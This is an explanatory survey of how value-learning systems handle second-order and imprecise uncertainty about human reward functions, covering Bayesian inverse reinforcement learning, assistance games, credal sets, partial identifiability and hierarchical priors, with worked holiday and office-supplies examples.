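# Second-order and imprecise uncertainty about human values in value learning systems

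## Value learning and three kinds of uncertainty about the reward

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, answers or demonstrations, in order to act on it. Researchers study it as an alternative to writing a machine's goal by hand, which easily goes wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

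Dewey (2011) introduced the term "value learners" in *Learning What to Value* for agents that learn and maximise a utility function they do not start with, provided their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. In the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Value learning*, the agent receives "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, based on what it has seen so far.

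A designer has to choose starting values for those probabilities and may have no good grounds for the choice. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about which starting probabilities are right. Uncertainty is imprecise when the evidence supports a range of starting probabilities but doesn't single out one.

### From choices to a reward function

A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is by a person's values. Economists and philosophers mostly call this a utility function. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir put the problem in probabilistic form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) because behaviour usually contains too little information to determine a single reward function. In their opening example, an agent moves among four states, and at least three quite different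 kinds of reward function explain its behaviour.

The method has three parts. The prior is the probability of each candidate reward function before any evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability that the person would have made the observed choices if a given candidate were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the evidence:

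P(reward | choices) = P(choices | reward) × P(reward) / P(choices)

People make mistakes, so the likelihood has to allow for them. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by 1, a person with β = 0 picks the better one half the time, so the choice carries no information. The probability rises to 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. When choices have later consequences, "value" means the total reward from taking the action now and acting optimally afterwards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same prior, likelihood and posterior, in a method that learns from the raw screen images of video games.

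Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps a person make office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes how much the person values paperclips relative to staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ and watches the person make two items. The person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. At the mean, these options are worth 75, 15 and 50 respectively, so it makes 90 staples.

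Now suppose the robot sees one of each. The uniform prior gives a mean of 1/2, so 50 of each (worth 50) beats 90 of either (worth 45). A different prior, with most of its weight near the lower end of the middle range, could give a mean of 0.4 after the same observation. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 54, so the robot makes staples. The person behaves the same way in both cases, and the robot acts differently only because its prior is different.

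Both calculations rest on expected utility, the standard rule for choice under uncertainty. For each act, one multiplies the payoff in each possible case by the probability of that case and adds up the products, then chooses the act with the highest total. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for an agent with a distribution over reward functions is the one that would be best if the average reward function were true. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in the various states, and the weights do not depend on which reward function is true. Averaging a policy's value over the reward functions therefore gives the same result as evaluating the policy once under the average reward function.

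That result implies that once an agent maximizing plain expected utility has no further chance to learn, it should choose the same act under a wide posterior as under a narrow one with the same mean. The spread matters earlier, as a reason to ask or to keep observing. It also matters to an agent with a risk-averse criterion, an option that Bajgar and colleagues include.

### Serving preferences the machine does not know

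A machine that has inferred a person's reward function should not adopt it as its own. If a robot learns that a person wants coffee in the morning, for example, it should not come to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give this example, proposed a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game, in which both players receive the human's reward but only the human knows the reward function. The robot's aim of maximising the human's reward stays fixed, and the robot gets better at achieving it as it learns. Bajgar and colleagues trace the general idea to three principles that Stuart Russell set out in 2019: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is at first uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

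The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. In the office-supplies game, a person with θ at 0.49 slightly prefers staples and would gain 1.02 by making two of them, against 1 for making one of each. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better overall by making one of each, despite gaining 0.02 less at first. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) adds that a machine's incentive to accept correction comes from its uncertainty about the utility function.

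All this assumes a prior over reward functions. In the original game, nature draws the reward function from a distribution that both players know, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human and robot have a common prior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes a different part of the model by letting the human's preferences vary from round to round, as long as nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins.

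In practice, reward functions don't come from a known distribution, so the designer has to choose a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several. A designer with no opinion can use a uniform prior. If most states probably matter little, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) or sharply peaked (Laplacian) prior around zero fits better. For a task with a goal, they suggest a prior that favours very high and very low rewards. For adventure games, they built a prior in which similar situations tend to have related rewards. These choices are sensible for mazes and adventure games, where the designer knows how the task works, but choosing a prior over a stranger's values is much harder.

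### The holiday example

Suppose an assistant has to book one of three holidays for a person who values either quiet or company. It does not know which, so there are two candidate reward functions. A remote cabin is worth 10 to someone who values quiet and 0 to someone who values company. A group tour has the opposite values, and a hotel is worth 4.5 to either. Based on the evidence, the probability that the person values quiet is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7.

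| Act | Reward if "quiet" | Reward if "company" | Expected utility at 0.4 | At 0.55 | At 0.7 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 4 to 7 |
| Group tour | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Hotel | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If p is the probability of "quiet", the cabin has an expected utility of 10p and the tour 10(1 − p). Both are linear in p, so their highest and lowest values fall at the two ends of the range. A designer who sets p to 0.55, the midpoint, will find the cabin clearly best, at 5.5 against 4.5 for each of the other options, while one who sets it to 0.4 will find the tour just as clearly best, at 6.

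The example also rests on the assumption that a 10 under one reward function is worth as much as a 10 under the other. Calculating expected utility requires some common scale, but the assistant has not learned this one.

### Three ways to be unsure

An assistant may be unsure of the reward while holding one precise prior. Suppose a travel agency has surveyed thousands of customers very similar to this one, and 55% wanted quiet. The assistant sets the probability at 0.55 and books the cabin. It may well be wrong about this person, but it has no doubt about the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls such a prospect risky, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known.

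An assistant may also be unsure of the prior and hold a distribution over priors, which statisticians call a hyperprior. Suppose the agency runs two websites, and 40 in 100 customers want quiet on one and 70 in 100 on the other, but the assistant doesn't know which site this booking came from. If each site supplies half the bookings, the probability of "quiet" is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, as before, so the cabin is again the better choice. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same structure to demonstrations of several tasks. Each task has its own reward function drawn from a common prior, and a hyperprior represents uncertainty about that prior.

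The remaining possibility is that the assistant is unsure of the prior and has only a set of candidates. Suppose there are no surveys or websites to consult. One designer reasons from the person's occupation and arrives at 0.7, another reasons from the person's age and arrives at 0.4, and neither can show that either argument deserves more weight. The assistant keeps every probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and prefers none of them. This is a credal set, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. The standard illustration is an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red is merely risky, because the probability of drawing red is known to be one third. A bet on blue is ambiguous, because the probability of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds.

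Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, argued that spreading weight evenly over the set, which would again give 0.55 in the holiday example, replaces the state of mind with a different one. In Levi's example, Miss Julie hesitates between two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, that a certain player will win a tennis match. If she treats these as rival hypotheses, one of them true, she must assign them probabilities of their own, x and 1 − x. Her probability of a win is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). Unless x is 0 or 1, this is a single number different from both, and she no longer hesitates between the two. Levi concluded that the members of such a set are permissible to use, but that they are neither true nor false and none is more probable than another.

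Other writers, including I. J. Good, did allow second-order probabilities, and Levi himself accepted them where the hypotheses concern objective chances. The two websites fit that exception, since there is a fact about which site the booking came from. No comparable fact decides between the occupation and the age. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) similarly argues that machine learning needs a second-order distribution when the truth is itself a distribution, but only an ordinary one for a fixed but unknown quantity. One person's reward function looks like a fixed quantity. On that reasoning, a hyperprior makes most sense when the person is drawn from a population, as in the agency's case.

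The same work describes sets as less informative than distributions but often easier to specify. According to *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), machine learning researchers commonly assume that these sets are closed and convex. In the holiday example, this means the set includes 0.4, 0.7 and every value between them.

### Incomplete values and divided groups

A set of reward functions can also describe a person whose own values are incomplete. For example, someone may care about both quiet and company but never have settled how much of one would make up for a loss of the other. Even an assistant that could read this person's mind would not find a single reward function there. This person is undecided between the cabin and the tour, rather than indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for telling the two apart. If the cabin becomes slightly better,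 say with a free breakfast, an indifferent person will now choose it because any small gain breaks a tie, but an undecided person may still be undecided.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use two utility functions to model a person who cannot rank every pair of options. In their example, the person prefers an option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 to one that scores 7.25 and 1.79, because it is better on both functions. A third option scores 9.1 and 8.88, which is worse than the first option on one function and better on the other, so the person keeps both the first and the third. If forced to choose between them, the person may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error. Benavoli and colleagues point out that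 annotators who supply preferences for language models usually face this kind of forced choice, since they must pick one of two answers and cannot reply that the two are incomparable.

The overlap in the mathematics makes this confusion easier. Benavoli and colleagues show that their choice rules for a person with several utilities coincide with known rules for choosing among gambles under a set of probabilities. The difference is that more evidence can narrow an assistant's doubt about which reward function a person has, but it cannot supply a trade-off that the person has never made.

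Disagreement within a group is a different case. Suppose 100 people travel together, 55 want quiet and 45 want company, and the assistant knows who wants what. The average reward is 5.5 for the cabin and 4.5 for the tour and the hotel, the same as for one person with a prior of 0.55. But the cabin is now certain to give 45 people nothing, whereas before it gave one person a 45% risk of getting nothing. Whether a good average justifies that is a question of fairness, which learning more about the travellers cannot answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a single human and left groups with competing objectives to a separate extension. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley takes a more radical view of objectives that cannot be reduced to one another, citing impossibility theorems proved by ethicists to argue that a generally intelligent machine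 should not have a utility function.

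## Why behaviour alone does not settle the prior

A designer who picks a poor prior may hope that evidence will correct it. Bayes' rule shows when it will. Dividing the rule for one candidate reward function, A, by the rule for another, B, cancels the term P(choices) and leaves the odds between them:

P(A | choices) / P(B | choices) = [P(choices | A) / P(choices | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If P(choices | A) = P(choices | B), then P(A | choices) / P(B | choices) = P(A) / P(B)

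Suppose the holiday assistant watches the person choose between a quiet café and a busy one, and each type of person values their preferred café higher by 1. At β = 1, someone who values quiet picks the quiet café 73% of the time, and someone who values company picks it 27% of the time. Each quiet choice therefore multiplies the odds on "quiet" by about 2.7. After five quiet choices in a row, a prior of 0.4 rises to 0.990 and a prior of 0.7 rises to 0.997, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

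Now suppose the assistant only sees the person choose between cheap and expensive flights, and both types prefer cheap flights equally strongly. After a thousand flights, the two priors are still 0.4 and 0.7, so one still leads the assistant to book the tour and the other leads it to book the cabin.

Even informative evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis about human values that starts at zero. It also cannot narrow a credal set that contains every prior probability strictly between 0 and 1, a problem known as belief inertia.

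The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares rival reward functions with a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative odds of the angel theory and general relativity, but this is harmless because both make the same predictions. It may not be harmless for preferences, because two sets of preferences can predict the same human behaviour and still lead to very different results once a machine maximises them.

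### Many reward functions behind one policy

A reward function is partially identifiable when several candidates fit the evidence equally well, however much evidence there is. These candidates make up the feasible reward set. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave an early description of such a set, characterising all the reward functions that make a given policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) optimal. The set always includes some useless members because, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification*, every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. The same is true of any constant reward, provided that the person cannot change how long the rewards keep coming.

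According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell responded by selecting the reward function under which the demonstrated policy beats its alternatives by a margin. That rule excludes constant rewards, but it only breaks ties between reward functions and adds no evidence about the person.

Other reward functions that fit the same behaviour are harder to dismiss. We can construct one by giving each situation s a number Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Each step adds the discounted number for the new situation and subtracts the number for the old one, so over a whole course of action everything added cancels except −Φ(start), which is the same whatever the person does. Without discounting, for example, a traveller who gains 5 on reaching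 an airport and loses 5 on leaving it will plan the same trips as one who doesn't care about airports.

This change is called potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the behaviour of a noisily rational expert determines the reward function only up to such a change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this is because choice probabilities depend only on differences in value between the available actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can also vary freely in cases that never arise.

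Answers to questions are also evidence, though some are more informative than others. Someone who values quiet will rank the cabin first, the hotel second and the tour last, but that ranking fits rewards of 10, 4.5 and 0 as well as it fits 10, 9 and 0. If the hotel were worth 9 to both types of person, an assistant with a prior of 0.55 that the person values quiet should book the hotel, because the cabin's expected utility is 5.5. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe a machine learning how much butter a cook likes in risotto. After 30 comparisons, its estimated utility curve produces the same preferences as the cook's true curve but does not match it.

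Choices between gambles reveal more. If the person is indifferent between the hotel and a gamble with a 45% chance of the cabin and a 55% chance of the tour, the hotel's utility is 45% of the way from the tour's to the cabin's. Such choices leave only the zero point and unit of the scale undetermined, which matters when an assistant compares one candidate's numbers with another's.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If a person follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β, how often they pick the worse option shows how much worse it is, whereas the choices of someone who never errs show only which option is better. But this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

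Ambiguity does no harm if the same act is optimal under every feasible reward function. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of evidence are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment that produced the evidence, though noiseless comparisons are a notable exception. But in a new environment, if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, a learned reward function may be essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different consequences from those in training. This is a serious limitation because an assistant is often most useful in situations where it has not yet seen the person choose.

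*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that observing people in sufficiently varied environments guarantees successful transfer, even when the reward function remains partly unknown. A single setting can be much less informative. In games between several agents, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that one fixed pair of policies may not be enough even to infer a reward function that reproduces the players' strategic behaviour.

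### Values or mistakes

So far the assistant has known how the person turns values into choices, whether perfectly or with Boltzmann noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including any biases. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is trivial because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

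Suppose a person has booked group tours for ten years. They may value company and choose well, or they may value quiet but always give in to friends who like tours. Both explanations can predict every booking equally well, so the odds between them never change. Yet a system should recommend another tour if the first is true and a quiet cabin if the second is. Asking the person may not help, because an answer is also behaviour, and the same pressure could produce a false one.

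A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a more worrying example. A machine might decide that a daily coffee drinker would prefer to drink less but can't. By similar reasoning, it might decide that people want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, since someone who tried it would then behave as if they wanted it.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Observing an optimal agent in enough environments removes much of that ordinary ambiguity, but more environments may not help here. The designer needs a prior over planners as well as reward functions, because the probability of a choice given a reward function is an average over planners, which is undefined without a probability for each planner.

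One might expect a preference for simple explanations to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing and simply acts as observed.
- The person values each observed action for its own sake and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
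- The person dislikes each observed action and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any complete explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each absurd explanation needs a program only slightly longer than that. A realistic explanation has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

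Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that realistic explanations are more complex is mostly qualitative, and they present it as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little space. This assumption also supports a result that does not depend on the conjecture. For any explanation, there is another of similar length in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that works against those values, so simplicity cannot settle whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

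Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that value learning needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

### Feasible sets from imperfect demonstrators

Recent work on feasible sets makes some of these assumptions explicit. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) translates each piece of evidence into a constraint on the reward function. If a demonstrator chose optimally, the true reward function must make their behaviour optimal. If they may have fallen short of optimal by up to some amount t, more reward functions satisfy the constraint. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy every constraint.

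In the holiday example, suppose the person books the tour, which is 10 worse than the cabin under "quiet". A designer who assumes that people fall short by at most 5 will rule out "quiet", while one who allows 10 will keep it. When the evidence only rules candidates in or out, the posterior over those that remain is the prior, rescaled to sum to one. Lazzati and Metelli note that most existing methods avoid weighting the remaining candidates by picking one arbitrarily and treating it as the true reward function. They propose to optimise for the worst-case candidate instead.

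*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short. Every new demonstrator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. If the demonstrators' combined knowledge covers enough of the task, the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would have given, even if none of them is nearly perfect.

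To test this, they used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals and demonstrators who each understood one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward function, where zero is ideal. With the new method, the shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that fitted a single reward function to the pooled data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often. In a test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools, each demonstrator knew one tool. With demonstrators for all five tools, the new method scored the correct response above a near miss about 75% of the time, while the standard method averaged 32%.

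A constant reward also satisfies all these constraints, since all behaviour scores equally under it. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be worse. Their method also needs limits on the demonstrators' errors, which they suggest tuning if the limits are unknown. Such a limit is a normative assumption, and if it is too strict, it can exclude the person's real values.

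### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

The evidence does not favour any candidate within the feasible set over another, so their relative weights come from the prior. A designer cannot make the prior neutral simply by giving every candidate equal weight, because which weights count as equal depends on how the candidates are described.

In the earlier example of the office-supplies robot, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose two designers know only that a paperclip is worth at most four staples, so θ lies between 0 and 0.8. One spreads probability evenly over θ, while the other spreads it evenly over the exchange rate, the number of staples a paperclip is worth, from 0 to 4.

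| Prior uniform over | Chance that a paperclip is worth more than a staple | Mean θ | Value of 90 staples | Value of 50 of each | Value of 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 37.5% | 0.40 | 54 | 50 | 36 |
| Exchange rate | 75% | 0.60 | 36 | 50 | 54 |

Both designers have the same information and use a uniform prior, but the first designer's robot makes staples and the second's makes paperclips. The same problem arises with a short list of candidates. If "quiet" and "company" each have a probability of 1/2, the cabin and the tour tie at 5. If the designer divides "company" into "company of friends" and "company of strangers", and the tour suits both, then with equal weights the probability of "quiet" falls to 1/3 and the tour wins by 6.7 to 3.3.

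The uniform prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggested for designers with no opinion has this defect too. In its common form, it gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) tested it in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* on an agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to a second place, where it has two actions. There are four policies, so one might expect each to have a 1/4 chance of being optimal.

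For a very patient agent, however, staying is best only if its reward is higher than that of both actions in the second place. The three rewards are equally likely to fall in any of six orders. Each policy of staying, combined with a given choice between the other two actions, is best in only one order and so has a probability of 1/6. Each policy of moving is best in two orders and has a probability of 1/3. The prior therefore favours moving by two to one before any behaviour is observed, because the second place offers two chances of a high reward.

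Lazzati and Metelli constructed priors that give every policy equal weight. These priors depend on the environment, so one that is balanced in one environment may be unbalanced in another. They offer these priors as a tool for averaging over the feasible set and do not assume that real reward functions come from such a distribution.

If the demonstrator chooses optimally, the resulting average, suitably rescaled, assigns a reward of 1 to each action they took and 0 to the alternatives in the situations they visited. This reward function matches the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which the person values each observed action for its own sake. In grid simulations where the machine's controls were the reverse of the demonstrator's, planning with this average tended to reproduce the demonstrator's actions, even though an action that moved the demonstrator right moved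 the machine left.

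## Hierarchical models: a probability distribution over priors

A designer who cannot defend any single prior over reward functions can assign probabilities to several priors and update those probabilities using evidence about many people. This hierarchical model has four levels. A hyperprior assigns probabilities to priors, a prior generates each person's reward function, and the reward function generates behaviour. The assistant observes only the behaviour and uses it to infer the reward functions and the prior.

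### Why the hierarchy makes no difference to a single choice

Suppose the hyperprior gives probability η(k) to prior k, which in turn gives probability p_k(r) to reward function r. Let u(a, r) be the value of act a if r is the true reward function. The expected utility of a is an average over priors of an average over reward functions:

EU(a) = Σ_k η(k) × [Σ_r p_k(r) × u(a, r)]

EU(a) = Σ_r [Σ_k η(k) × p_k(r)] × u(a, r)

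The second line swaps the order of the sums, which works because u(a, r) does not depend on which prior r came from. The bracket in that line is the average prior, p̄(r). Two hyperpriors with the same average prior therefore give every act the same expected utility. In the travel agency's case, a probability that is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7 leads to the same booking as a definite 0.55. Adding more levels makes no difference, since each one also averages out.

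Evidence about one person doesn't change this. The probability of that person's choices depends on their reward function and not on the prior it came from, so the posterior is proportional to P(choices | r) × p̄(r). An assistant with one customer and no data about anyone else gains nothing from a hyperprior, except perhaps an easier way to specify p̄. This result assumes that the assistant maximizes expected utility. Under smooth ambiguity aversion, for example, the assistant values an act less if its expected utility varies widely across the priors.

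### Why it matters for learning about many people

Hyperpriors with the same average can still imply different things about several people together. *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Brewer, 2026) explains that averaging over a hyperprior usually leaves the lower-level unknowns dependent on one another, so learning one provides information about the others. Statisticians call this borrowing information, and *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2025) analyses how shared hyperparameters affect it.

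Let p be the unknown share of the agency's customers who want quiet. A Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient hyperprior for p, with a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1,1) is flat from 0 to 1, while Beta(50,50) has about 95% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Both have a mean of 0.5, so both give a probability of 1/2 that any one new customer wants quiet. But the probability that two new customers both want quiet is 1/3 under Beta(1,1) and just over 1/4 under Beta(50,50), because the first customer's preference is stronger evidence about the second's under Beta(1,1).

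If h customers want quiet and t want company, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + h, b + t). In effect, Beta(1, 1) starts with 2 imaginary customers and Beta(50, 50) with 100.

| Hyperprior | Probability that the next customer wants quiet, before any evidence | After 8 of 10 want quiet | After 800 of 1,000 want quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.50 | 58/110 ≈ 0.53 | 0.77 |

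The choice of hyperprior can change what the assistant books. Suppose the hotel is worth 6 to either type of person. Before seeing any customers, both assistants book the hotel, since the cabin and the tour are each worth 5. After seeing that 8 of 10 customers want quiet, the assistant with the flat hyperprior values the cabin at 7.5 and books it. The other assistant values the cabin at 5.3 and still books the hotel.

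A hyperprior also limits what an assistant can learn. Suppose the assistant allows only for the agency's two websites, where the shares of customers who want quiet are 0.4 and 0.7. If 8 of 10 customers from the same site want quiet, its estimate for that site rises from 0.55 to 0.69. Further customers can't raise the estimate above 0.7, even if they all want quiet.

### Learning from several demonstrators

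In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) apply the same idea to whole reward functions. The demonstrations may come from one expert doing several tasks or from several experts with different preferences doing the same task. The hyperprior is a distribution over joint priors on rewards and policies, so the system learns both what demonstrators tend to want and how they tend to act on it.

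One version of the model assumes soft-max behaviour, another name for the Boltzmann rule, and writes the reliability parameter β as c. It treats each demonstrator's c as an unknown drawn from a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers, whose two parameters are also uncertain. For rewards, it uses a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total among the states. Without a fixed total, doubling every reward and halving c would leave behaviour unchanged, so the system could not distinguish strong preferences from careful choices.

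The simplest sampling algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a candidate prior from the hyperprior.
2. For each demonstration, draw a reward function and a value of c from that candidate.
3. Work out the soft-max policy for each pair and the probability it gives to the demonstrated actions.
4. Multiply these probabilities across all the demonstrations to get the candidate's weight.
5. Repeat many times, then rescale the weights to sum to one.

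The weighted candidates approximate the posterior over priors. Averaging the reward functions sampled for a task, using the same weights, gives an estimate of that task's reward function. The method is inefficient with long demonstrations because almost every random draw fits them badly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also used a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which proposes changes to the current sample and tends to keep those that fit better.

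They considered the soft-max form "rather awkward and hard to justify", and offered a second version with a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator's behaviour is. Suppose a person books the group tour, which is optimal under "company" and falls short by 10 under "quiet". The designer gives a probability to each possible limit on such shortfalls, rather than choosing a single limit as in the earlier discussion of feasible sets. An exponential distribution with a mean of 10 puts 63% of its weight on limits below 10, which rule out "quiet", and 37% on limits above 10, which allow both candidates. If the two candidates share that 37% equally, the probability of "quiet" is 18%. With a mean of 5, it would be 7%.

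For longer tasks, the system first infers a posterior over the demonstrator's policies and samples K policies from it. It computes each policy's shortfall under each candidate reward function, then averages over policies and limits. For a finite list of reward functions with values between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved that the expected error in the estimated values is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

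where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.70, on a scale that runs up to 20. More samples reduce this error but do nothing to correct a poor choice of prior. Splitting the weight equally among the surviving candidates is also a choice of prior, with the problems that any uniform prior has.

The experiments used small artificial environments. In a five-state chain with γ = 0.95, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler did slightly better than simple sampling, averaged over 1,000 runs. In another chain experiment, with 10 demonstrations and 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks, the hierarchical soft-max model's advantage over a program that imitated the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. With long demonstrations of a single task, the near-optimality model consistently beat the imitator, while the soft-max model with simple sampling improved only slowly.

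A more direct test of the hierarchy used randomly generated environments with 20 tasks, one 50-step demonstration per task and values of c from 2 to 8, averaged over 100 runs. A flat model, which assumed one reward function for every demonstration, found better policies than the demonstrators used, and the hierarchical model found clearly better ones still. With c fixed at 8, the hierarchical model's advantage grew as the number of tasks increased, while the flat model slowly got worse. The rewards in this test came from a hierarchy like the one the hierarchical model assumed, so the result does not show how well the method works for people whose values follow some other pattern.

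*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a prior that lets the data determine the number of reward function types. On a 10-by-10 grid with two types of demonstrator, its method grouped the demonstrations perfectly, while a standard method did no better than chance.

### Estimating the prior from data

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf contrast their method with empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior that best fits the data, for example by maximum likelihood. If 8 of 10 customers want quiet, maximum likelihood sets p to 0.8. After a single customer who wants quiet, it sets p to 1, and an assistant that treated this as known could never conclude that a later customer wanted company. A full hierarchy starting from Beta(1,1) would raise its estimate of p only to 2/3. With thousands of customers, the two methods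 give almost the same answer, and empirical Bayes is often easier to compute.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies empirical Bayes to people who rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some raters use the whole scale, while others cluster their scores or start from a different baseline. The method pulls each rater's estimated adjustment towards the population average:

final estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average

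ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance between raters and V is the variance due to sampling error in one rater's estimate. A rater with few scores has a large V, so the final estimate stays close to the average.

Among 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a score was 25.5 points with one adjustment for everyone, 23.7 with a separate fit for each rater, and 23.3 with this compromise. Most of the gain came from treating raters separately. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers a rater preferred stayed at 68% with the compromise, because stretching or shifting a rater's scale does not change the order of the answers. The method corrects for differences in how people report their preferences, but it cannot detect that two people prefer different answers.

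### A prior learned from a chatbot's earlier users

Language models serve many people who each provide little evidence about their preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a common way to model differences between annotators is to give each one a separate rationality parameter, but this reduces their differences to one number that stays the same in every context. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that represents each user's preferences as a distribution and learns a prior that all users share. On three benchmarks, the method outperformed earlier ones, including several that make a single best guess for each user in isolation.

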